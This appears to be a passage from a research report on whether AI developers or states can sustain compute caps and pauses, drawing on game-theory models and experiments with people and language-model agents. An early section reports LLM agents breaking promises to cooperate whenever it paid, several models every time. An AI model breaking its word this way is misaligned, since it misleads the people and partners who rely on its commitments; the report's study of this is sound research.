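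The overall figure overstates how often models betrayed anyone, because it includes broken promises that did not harm the group. In a fishing game, for example, players keep what they catch unless the total is high enough to destroy the stock. An agent that says it will take two fish and then takes three has broken its promise, but Shi and colleagues do not count this as harm to the group if the stock survives. When breaking a promise would benefit the agent and harm the group, the models broke it 38.4% of the time.

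The models behind that average behaved very differently. In the three-player public-goods game, each contributed token returns only half a token to the contributor, so a player always gains by breaking a promise to contribute. The detailed results imply that GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B broke every such promise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke about half of them, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

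The experiment made promises easy to break. The prompt told each model to maximise its payout, nobody could respond to a breach, and the researchers assigned the announcements. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. There is reason to be cautious about that inference, because people in Vanberg's experiment felt much less bound by promises that someone else had made. Shi and colleagues also report that most of the models' explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have considered the promise without mentioning it.

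*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Four small open models played ten-round games without being told how long the games would last. In half the games, each agent wrote a one-sentence message before every round. Messages cut the rate at which agents changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents cooperated in 72.3% of rounds with messages, up from 42.2% without them.

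Repetition probably explains more of the difference than payoffs do, since a partner could retaliate only in the ten-round games. Payoffs alone do not explain it, because Lorè and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma uses the two developers' base payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and defecting also always gives a player a higher payoff in a single round of Shi and colleagues' public-goods game.

The two studies also measure different things. Lorè and colleagues mainly measure whether an agent repeats its last action, so an agent that promised restraint and defected every time would count as steady. The rise in mutual cooperation is better evidence that messages helped, but much of it came from two models that behaved strangely without them. Across the four games, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their action every round, even in a game where one action was always better. In the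 prisoner's dilemma, messages raised cooperation from 44% to 91% for Qwen and from 48% to 76% for Granite. The other two models, Falcon and Gemma, already cooperated about 71% of the time without messages and gained around 10 percentage points with them.

These findings are compatible, because a model can play more steadily when it exchanges messages with a partner over several rounds and still break a promise when the game ends immediately afterwards. But the studies used different models, instructions and games, and neither study varied these one at a time.

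### When a person plays against an AI

A third experiment gives some support to the idea that repetition matters. For *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) recruited 234 people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. The model opened by cooperating in at least 89% of games and rarely defected first. In Shi and colleagues' one-round game, the closely related GPT-5 had broken every promise to contribute. The instructions and partners also differed, so repetition is not the only possible explanation.

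Each person played seven games, and after each round a game had an 80% chance of continuing. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. With these payoffs, the grim trigger strategy can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.35, and a player needs to be only about 27% confident that the other will cooperate. Restraint was therefore fairly easy to justify.

| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which both cooperated |
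|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83.2% |
| Another person | Before every round | 69.0% |

One conversation produced nearly all of the increase in cooperation. Chatting before every round added only 2 points more, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 opened cooperatively even when it could not chat, so the conversation mainly changed what people did. About 40% of participants played as if they always defected when there was no chat, and almost none did when there was. People could also learn to trust the model from its behaviour, but more slowly. In the games without chat, mutual cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

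It is less certain that the rate was higher against the AI than against another person. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before every round but 40 with each other, because the AI took time to reply. The human pairs also played at a different university. By the last three games, the gap was 12 points and no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

Some of the behaviour behind these results could be a problem for a limit on AI. With chat before every round, 40% of people seemed to cooperate with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% of those facing another person. This estimate is rough because participants had few defections to react to. They kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish. People who stop watching a reliable partner are easy to exploit, and a rival could give the same model different instructions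 once people trusted it. The experiment cannot show how people would react to that, because this AI almost never cheated first.

### The same game with a different prompt or model

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models in the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people, in which players choose between safe and unsafe development, and extends it to as many as five players. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, but its unsafe choices create a risk of losing everything it has earned.

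A company earns more on average from a small breach than from always or never choosing the unsafe option. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always develops safely. If the company also always develops safely, it ties and earns 59 points. If it makes one unsafe choice, it pulls ahead but has a 10% chance of losing everything, so it averages about 99 points. If it chooses the unsafe option every time, it averages only about 12. An agent that miscalculates these averages may look cautious or reckless when it has only made an arithmetic error.

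Pham and colleagues tested whether the models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Some recited the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. A model's later choices could change when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or changed the codes it used to answer, even though the rules stayed the same. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe development also responded differently to risk, to a rival's last move and to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. The researchers call these results exploratory. The results are better evidence that the models lack a common policy than that any particular model would race.

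Small changes in wording altered results in other experiments too. Teo tested four names for the same penalty. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt called the penalty "punishment" and 5.9 when the prompt used "points". That gap is twice as large as the biggest effect of punishment in Teo's main comparison. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a penalty called a "fee" raised contributions slightly, from 15.6 to 16.0. No label produced a gain close to the 12 tokens seen in people, so the models' failure to match people depends less on wording than the size or direction of the effect does.

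Some of the benefit of messages may have little to do with their content. Lorè and colleagues replayed their Qwen agents' decisions with different text in the prompt. A partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 13 points compared with no message, but unrelated sentences about the colour of the sky and grass reduced it by 7. But messages made Falcon or Gemma less steady when the prompt described certain games as social or team interactions.

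The baseline may vary even when the set-up is unchanged. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments, agents without messages or lessons earned an average of 211.7 tokens in one set of games and 184.4 in another, although the rules appear to be the same. That gap is nearly half as large as the loss they attribute to talk. Differences between models are even larger, and Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in 38 games in which cooperation rates varied forty-eight-fold.

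The most dependable finding is that talk helps models coordinate, because it appears in several model families and in both small and large models. The estimates of how often models break promises, or how they use sanctions, apply only to the models and prompts tested. Two developers that wanted agents to manage their cap would have to test the exact versions they planned to use, under the real instructions and with opportunities to cheat. They would also have to repeat the tests after every update to the model or prompt, since it could change how an agent treats promises its predecessor made.

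## When some parties gain more from defecting than others

The two developers in the base example have the same payoffs, so if the cap is worth keeping for one, it is worth keeping for both. Real companies have different payoffs. A start-up running out of money may gain far more from a secret training run than a conglomerate that earns its money from advertising, and one company may be a year ahead of another. A cap that two such companies sign will last only if the one with more to gain from breaking it keeps it.

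### Four ways in which developers differ

Someone who talks of developers having "different incentives" may mean any of four things:

- **A larger gain from defecting (higher T).** The start-up may need one impressive model to survive, while the conglomerate does not.
- **A smaller loss from mutual defection (higher P).** A company that also rents computing power to its competitors might do quite well in an open race, so the threat of one hardly scares it.
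- **Less exposure to shared harm.** Askell and colleagues note that a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that. A small company reaches this ceiling sooner.
- **A lead or a lag in capability.** This affects several payoffs at once and changes as the companies develop.

The grim trigger formula, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), shows how the first three affect developer B when R stays at 3.

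| Developer B | T | P | Lowest δ at which B keeps the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payoffs as A | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gains more from defecting | 6.5 | 1 | 0.636 |
| Loses less from mutual defection | 5 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Bears half of the shared harm | 5.5 | 2 | 0.714 |

The last row assumes the base payoffs already include an expected harm of 1 when one developer exceeds the cap and 2 when both do. A developer that bears only half of this harm gains more by cheating and loses less in the race that follows, so lower exposure to harm creates both of the first two problems.

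The table has no row for being ahead or behind because the effect could go either way. A follower may gain a lot from a breach that takes it past the leader, but it also expects to do badly in an open race, and these two considerations push its threshold in opposite directions. Askell and colleagues cite research on races with no finish line, in which the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

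The remedies differ too. Retaliation works poorly on a developer with a high P, so the others need a different penalty. Liability insurance might help with a developer that is too small to pay for the harm it causes. For a developer with a high T, the simplest remedy may be paying it to comply.

### Paying the more tempted developer

Suppose T is 5 for A and 6.5 for B, with R = 3 and P = 1 for both. Their thresholds for δ are 0.5 and 0.636. If δ is 0.6, A has enough reason to keep the cap as long as B does, but B will break it.

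A developer that cheats gets T for one quarter and P afterwards, which is worth the same as getting (1 − δ)T + δP every quarter. That comes to 2.6 for A and 3.2 for B. Mutual restraint gives them 3 each, so A is 0.4 a quarter better off keeping the cap than cheating, while B is 0.2 worse off. If A pays B between 0.2 and 0.4 every quarter, both prefer to keep the cap.

A has to pay at the end of the quarter, after B has complied, because otherwise B could take the money and cheat anyway. A is then tempted to keep the money, but if that ended the deal, A would lose more than it saved. Even at the highest payment, A would save 0.4 once and lose 1.6 in every later quarter, and those later losses add up to 2.4 at this discount factor.

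When the developers can make payments to each other, mutual restraint only has to produce enough for the two of them combined. Here they need 5.8 a quarter and have 6. If B's T rises to 9, B needs 4.2 a quarter and the two need 6.8 together, but they still have only 6. No division of 6 will then satisfy both, however long they talk.

Several changes could make the second case workable:

- An outsider, such as a government, could add at least 0.8 a quarter.
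- A penalty could reduce what B gets by cheating. A penalty of 3 would be enough by itself, and a penalty of 2 would be enough if A also paid B 0.4.
- The developers could become more confident that their dealings will continue. With payments they need a δ of at least 0.667, while B on its own would need 0.75.

If developers can pay each other, they may find a deal that suits them better than the cap. In the base example, a lone defector and its victim earn 5 between them, less than the 6 from mutual restraint. When B's T is 6.5, they earn 6.5 between them, so B could exceed the cap and pay A 3.1 a quarter to stay within it. A would end up with 3.1 and B with 3.4. Both would earn more than if they kept the cap without payments, and at a δ of 0.6 neither would gain by backing out. With a T of 9, the deal is even more attractive. Everyone outside the deal would still face the extra danger from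 B's research, so an oversight body that lets developers pay each other has to make sure that the payments are for restraint by both.

### What happens when unequal people share

People with equal shares in a commons can agree on a total and divide it evenly. Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), in *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, studied whether communication still works when some users can take more than others, and found that it substantially raised the groups' efficiency. Users with unequal capacities may still disagree over who should get what, and according to the 1992 working-paper version, this conflict can cause self-governance to fail. That version describes three set-ups. In two of them, players had complete information and received their unequal capacities at random in one and by auction in the other. In the third, players received their capacities at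 random and had incomplete and unequal information.

Like the auction players, AI developers paid for their capacity, and a company may feel more entitled to use chips it bought than chips it happened to receive. But developers also keep much about their compute secret, as in the third set-up.

Communication also helped unequal players in an experiment by Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011). Groups had to reach a fixed total through repeated contributions, and if they failed, their members had a 50% chance of losing all their remaining money. Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, while communication made them much more likely to reach it. Successful groups tended to reduce the inequality during the game, and their rich players showed early that they were willing to pay more.

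That doesn't always happen. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a similar experiment in which the poorer participants gave significantly more than the richer ones, sometimes twice as much.

Restraint is easier to sustain with a fixed target than under a cap. If a group is just short of the target, a selfish member may still want to make up the difference, because otherwise it risks losing everything. A selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma never has this reason to contribute. The closest evidence on unequal players in that kind of game comes from *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019). The study recruited 436 people online and had pairs of them contribute to a shared fund for at least 20 rounds. It multiplied each player's contribution by that player's productivity, then split the fund equally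 between the two.

Full contribution can be an equilibrium only if each player satisfies this condition:

δ × (partner's endowment × partner's productivity) / 2 ≥ own endowment × (1 − own productivity / 2)

The right side is what the player saves by contributing nothing this round. The left side reflects what the player would lose once the partner stopped contributing. A rich player saves a lot by contributing nothing and loses little when a poor partner stops, so the poor partner can't do much to deter the rich one.

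For *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) ran the same kind of game in person with 550 people. The table puts their results next to the lowest δ that the condition allows, using Hauser and colleagues' productivities. In the unequal pairs, one player had three times the other's endowment.

| Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ for full contribution | Share of endowments that pairs contributed |
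|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.6 each | 0.25 | About 70% |
| Unequal | 1.6 each | 0.75 | Significantly lower |
| Equal | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | About 70% |
| Unequal, richer player more productive | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | About 70% |
| Unequal, richer player less productive | 1.9 and 1.3 | None is high enough | About 55% |

People contributed least where the condition was hardest to meet, although even in the last row they gave more than half. Inequality was harmless when the richer player was also more productive. Hauser and colleagues got the same result in their online games, where cooperation quickly broke down if the richer player was less productive. When players are equally productive and one has more than four times as much as the other, no discount factor makes full contribution an equilibrium, so the games could not have used a ratio much beyond three to one.

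For AI, productivity would be how much a developer's restraint adds to everyone's safety. If the company with the most compute is also at the frontier, its restraint probably protects the others most, which resembles the favourable case. A company with a huge stock of chips but mediocre models is more of a problem, because it would give up a lot by keeping a strict cap, its restraint would make the others only slightly safer, and smaller rivals could do little to punish it.

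The experiments also show which sharing rules people use. In Hauser and colleagues' favourable case, most rich players matched the fraction their partner gave, even though this meant contributing three times as much. In the unfavourable case, players followed no clear rule, and rich players often matched only the amount their partner gave.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, rich players gave more than poor players but a smaller share of what they had. Among another 554 people, who played with a fixed target, unequal endowments reduced the groups' total payoffs. Wang and colleagues suggest that rich players may favour equal amounts and poor players equal fractions, so each side can think its own rule is the fair one. Talk helped unequal players in the experiments by Hackett and colleagues and by Tavoni and colleagues, so it could well settle this kind of disagreement too.

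### When a frontrunner and a laggard would each pause

Players in those games had unequal resources, but neither could overtake the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. One state is ahead, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer harm C. A state that paused never loses control of its system, while one that raced does so with probability d, which the researchers set at 15%.

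If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause when

d(1 + C) ≥ W × m × (1 − e^(−d/σ)).

Here m is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, so it is small for the frontrunner and large for the laggard, and σ represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build such a system. The left side is the expected loss from winning dangerously instead of safely, which includes the lost prize of 1 as well as C. On the right, m × (1 − e^(−d/σ)) is the share of a racing state's victories that it would have missed by pausing, and W is the value of each of those victories. A state should pause if the expected loss from danger exceeds the value of the extra victories that racing brings.

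If the rival races, the condition is stricter:

d(1 + C) ≥ (1 − d) × W × m × (e^(d/σ) − 1).

The table gives the lowest C that satisfies each condition when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. In the last column, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| | States level | Frontrunner well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0 |
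| Laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" that follow from such thresholds. If the states are level and C is below 1.6, both race ("Preemption"). Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the stag hunt ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). When the frontrunner is well ahead and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, it pauses and the laggard races to overtake it ("Subversion").

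Reassurance can change the outcome only in the Trust world, where each state would pause if it believed the other would. With these values, that world no longer occurs once the frontrunner's chance of winning on equal terms exceeds about 79%. In the Subversion world, the laggard races because it already knows that the frontrunner will pause.

In that case, the frontrunner could pay the laggard to pause. If C is 2.5, the laggard gets about 0.18 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, while its pause would raise the frontrunner's payoff from 0.48 to 0.88. Any payment between 0.06 and 0.40 would therefore leave both better off. Because the states choose only once, a third party would need to hold the money until the laggard had complied.

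A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. At W = 0.7, the threshold for level states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. A promise to share the benefits of a safe system could therefore partly replace a payment, if the laggard believed it. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier, and doubling σ lowers the same threshold from 1.6 to just under 0.8.

The model makes a moratorium look easier by assuming that both states put the same value on a catastrophe, which leaves out the case where one of them feels less exposed. It also makes a moratorium look harder, because its "pause" is really slow and perfectly safe development, which one state still wins. In a true halt nobody would win, so the state that was behind could hold back without accepting near-certain defeat. The model also has no later rounds in which a state could punish a breach.

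Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, and point to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These show that people worry more, but they don't show that any government considers a catastrophe several times as bad as a safe victory is good. A government that did, and that accepted the 15% risk estimate, would often want to pause even without an agreement. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The inequalities follow from the assumptions, so the dispute is about which values to use in them.

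### How people behave in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a race in which both players start level, and their choices between safe and unsafe development put them ahead or behind. After each round, players saw what their rival had done and how far each of them had got. The researchers ran the experiment online between June 2024 and July 2025, recruited 471 people and kept 338 in the main analysis.

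In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the ceiling (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For example, a player who chose it in half the rounds under the 60% ceiling had a 30% risk. Losers always kept their points.

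How much two players gain by both holding back depends on the ceiling. In a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe would average about 61 points under the 10% ceiling, 27 under the 60% ceiling and 7 under the 90% ceiling. Players therefore gained nothing by holding back together under the 10% ceiling.

After the first round, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time under the 10% ceiling and 56% of the time under each of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for other variables. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% ceiling after behaviour in the first sessions surprised them. They had registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected less unsafe development under the 90% ceiling than under the 60%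 one, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict their choices.

Of the possible predictors of unsafe choices that the researchers then explored, the rival's last move was the strongest. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players whose first choice was unsafe also made more unsafe choices later.

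The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was clearest when both players had just chosen safe development. Each step behind then raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, the estimates suggest that players who had just chosen unsafe development while their rival chose safe development were slightly more likely to repeat that choice if they were ahead.

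A further analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that analysis, the effects of the rival's last move and the player's position both just missed significance (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from two reckless people happening to be paired. It still seems likely that people respond to a rival's recklessness, because conditional strategies are common in other repeated games, but we can't tell from this experiment how strongly.

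The experiment suggests that a breach a rival can see may provoke another and, more tentatively, that a previously careful developer becomes less careful as it falls behind. It does not test communication, because players could not exchange messages or make promises, and no player started with a larger prize or less exposure to the setback. Nobody has yet tested this race with players who can talk, or with a leader who can pay the follower to stay careful.

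### Equal cuts, equal caps and payments

Dividing a limit raises the question of what "equal" means. Suppose company A, again with 100 units of compute, and company B, with 50, agree to use no more than 90 units between them for capability research. They could divide the 90 units in at least three ways.

| Rule | A may use | B may use | A gives up | B gives up | A's research compute as a multiple of B's |
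|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 70 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Proportional caps | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Equal caps | 45 | 45 | 55 | 5 | 1 |

Equal cuts match the rule that Wang and colleagues expect rich players to like, in which everyone contributes the same amount. This would favour A so strongly that B would probably refuse. Equal caps instead favour B, because they take away A's lead. Proportional caps are the obvious compromise because they preserve the ratio between the companies. Most rich players also followed a proportional rule when the richer player was the more productive one.

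But a rule that seems fair can still fail, because it has to leave each company with at least what it could get by cheating, and that may have little to do with the company's size. If B is the more tempted company, as in the example with T = 6.5, it may break a proportional cap that an arbitrator would call fair. If A is the more tempted, equal caps would make matters worse.

Moving from proportional to equal caps in effect transfers research capacity from A to B, without the companies having to admit that one is compensating the other. But A can't take back what B learns from an extra quarter of research, whereas it could stop paying money the next quarter. The research also makes B a stronger rival, so B might need still more to stay in the agreement later. Loosening B's cap without tightening A's avoids a quarrel over shares, but it raises the total and so increases the danger that the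 limit was meant to reduce. Money is therefore the better way to close a small difference in the temptation to defect.

The drawback of payments is that they reward a company for seeming tempted to cheat. If B's T is really 5, B will keep the cap at a δ of 0.6 without payment, but it would still like A to believe that T is 6.5. B's claim is cheap talk, because B would make it whether or not it were true. If A pays 0.2 a quarter, it keeps 2.8. If A refuses, it gets 3 when B is bluffing but the equivalent of only 0.6 when B is not, since B then cheats and a race follows. A therefore does better to pay whenever it thinks the chance that B is telling the truth is more than about one in twelve.

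Paying developers not to defect could become expensive if there are ten of them, because each has the same reason to claim it is about to defect. A newcomer might also start a research programme mainly to be paid to stop it. Evidence that is hard to fake would help, such as audited accounts or signed customer orders for the next model. The parties could also offer compensation that is worth more to an honest partner than to a bluffer. For example, access to A's safety research is worth most to a company that intends to use it.

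## Detecting a breach in time to respond

Paying a tempted developer to keep a cap, or threatening it if it doesn't, makes sense only if someone can tell whether it complied. The repeated games described so far mostly assume that each company learns at the end of the quarter what the other has done. A real developer that exceeds its cap in January might hide this until the following winter. The other parties would then need time to agree on what happened, and more time to restart the research they had paused.

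### Seeing a breach, agreeing on it and making it costly

In a system of sanctions, someone has to detect a breach, the parties have to agree that it counts as one, and someone has to penalize it. Gan points out that a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, separated much the same tasks: collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

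Experiments often combine monitoring with punishment. In Ostrom's two-market game, players could see what each member had invested only if they could also fine each other, so some of the benefit of fines may have come from this visibility. If so, an oversight body that publishes reliable figures but can't fine anyone might achieve more than the talk-only groups did.

Talk is most useful for agreeing on what counts as a breach. Two companies can settle in advance whether retraining an old model counts toward the cap, how to convert between types of chip, and how large an overrun has to be before it matters. Researchers who study verification have mostly left such questions to negotiators. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but takes no position on which research an agreement should ban. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should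 happen after someone detects a violation.

Talk is less useful for detecting a breach, because a company that is cheating will not say so, though its employees might. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects, and suggests copying a US securities programme that gives informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way, so that several people would have to lie to hide a breach. These reports and statements are still only words, but they aren't cheap talk if the law protects informants and punishes false statements. Companies can also compare their private observations, as in the theory of exchanged reports, which can help if a cheat can't predict what its rival will report.

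Communication alone can penalize a breach only by embarrassing the violator. It can also help the parties harmed by the breach decide to abandon the cap together, but then the harm to the violator comes from the resulting race.

### How much delay a threat can survive

Suppose B starts exceeding the cap and A responds only after L quarters, by exceeding it forever. B earns T in each of the L quarters and P in every quarter after that. If B had kept the cap, it would have earned R throughout. Keeping the cap is at least as good when

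R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L × P/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the grim-trigger condition with δ^L in place of δ, and the two are the same when L is 1. A longer delay gives the eventual punishment less weight in B's decision. With the base payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the right side is 0.5, so the threat works with a delay of six quarters (0.9^6 is 0.53) but not seven (0.9^7 is 0.48).

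The delay L includes the time A takes to notice the breach, establish that it happened and restart its own research. If noticing takes two quarters and the other steps take one each, L is four. That is short enough when T is 5, only just short enough when T is 6.5, and too long when T is 9.

| B's payoff from cheating (T) | Longest delay, in whole quarters | Longest delay if each quarter of cheating has a 5% chance of a decisive breakthrough | Chance of detection per quarter that deters B |
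|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 11% |
| 6.5 | 4 | 2 | 19% |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 33% |

The table uses δ = 0.9, R = 3 and P = 1. In the third column, a breakthrough again lets B earn T forever without punishment. A probability b of a breakthrough each quarter has the same effect as multiplying δ by 1 − b, so even a small b leaves much less time to respond.

The last column replaces the fixed delay with random detection. An inspector has the same chance of discovering the breach in each quarter of cheating, and A responds in the next quarter. With a T of 5, an 11% chance is enough to deter B, even though B could then cheat for nine quarters on average before being caught. A predictable delay of nine quarters would not deter B, because B could count on cheating for all nine without a response. When detection is random, B risks losing nearly everything after one quarter. An annual inspection on a known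 date therefore deters less than surprise inspections that take just as long on average to find a breach.

These calculations assume that A can still retaliate effectively after several quarters, and that A can't work out what B is doing from its own falling profits. If A could, the delay would be shorter.

### Models hidden until release

Developers usually have models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh extend their two-firm race to include this by assuming that each new model stays secret for a fixed time before its developer releases it. Profits and danger depend on the released models. If a firm speeds up, its rival sees nothing until the first of the faster-developed models comes out, and by then the firm has more of them still unreleased. Even if the rival then races too, the firm keeps the lead it built in secret.

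The lag the firms can tolerate depends on the risk. In the earlier example, pacing together is worth 0.4 to each firm. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to that example, with a constant hazard above the safety threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing if the rival responds at once | Value of racing if the rival never responds | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
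| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.385 | Any |

In the model, detection speed matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, where a firm would race if it could do so unnoticed but not if it expected a quick response. At a hazard of 0.4, it would race even if its rival responded at once, and at 1.1 it would pace even if its rival never noticed a race. The model's units of time don't correspond to months or years, but its detection lags can be compared with each other. The longest lag that still deters racing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

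Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside specialist who works inside the company and follows its research (an "embedded evaluator"). Amodei has proposed this kind of arrangement. Such a commitment makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

The model also leaves out some of the harm a hidden system can do. In the model, an unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody, but a real company could use one to speed up its research or could lose control of it before release. Both possibilities strengthen the case for looking inside companies, but they also mean the table can't show how long a lag would be safe in practice.

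Better visibility can also make things worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that stopping is permanent and that each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the delay is usually short, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster detection can do harm because each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. Partial transparency between wary companies could therefore leave each waiting for the other to stop, which is a reason to have them start a limit on the same day.

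### Why a pause between two countries can run out of time

Detection also costs money, and there is a limit to what each party will pay for it. Gan's model of a pause between two countries includes both this cost and the time available to respond. One country leads the other by six months. They can agree on a level of monitoring, which both pay for, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If one advances, monitoring may reveal it in time for the other to restart its own programme.

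In this report's letters, the payoffs are again R = 2.5, T = 3.2, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time and 1.0 if somebody does. For the average of these to be no more than 2.5, the chance of being caught has to be at least

(T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2 = 32%.

Here, this fraction is the minimum chance that any punishment comes. It also appears in the delay formula, where it limits how far delay can discount a punishment that is certain to come.

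Suppose monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, and the injured country has w months to act on a breach. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32%, enough to deter, when mw is 0.383. A country with 12 months to respond therefore needs about 0.032 findings a month. Monitoring at that rate would deter even though the average wait for a finding would be 31 months.

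Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Keeping the pause instead of racing adds 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0), so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that maximum, mw reaches 0.383 only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls these 6.89 months the critical window. If a country has less time than this to respond, adequate monitoring would reduce its payoff by more than the pause adds.

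The time available to respond to a breach shrinks during the pause. Neither country's capability changes, but both keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause does its own research at twice the speed of one that starts on the first day. The follower also learns from the leader's past work, and extra compute doesn't speed up that learning, so the time it needs to catch up falls by less than half.

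| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

From month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, the countries can no longer sustain the pause voluntarily. Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. An inspector who only compared the two countries' models would notice no change, because the capability gap would be the same as on the first day.

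A fixed standard for inspections has the same problem. Detecting a breach after ten months is soon enough if the breach starts at the beginning of the pause, but too late if it starts at month 12. The parties could tighten the standard each year or end the pause earlier. They could also limit new chips, since growth in compute shortens the window. Gan gives results for several other changes to the example.

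| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The injured country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The injured country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower relies less on the leader's ideas and more on its own research | 2.5 |
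| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The result with cheaper monitoring stops at month 31.8 because by that point the follower could not catch up before the pause ends as scheduled at month 36 and the leader restarts.

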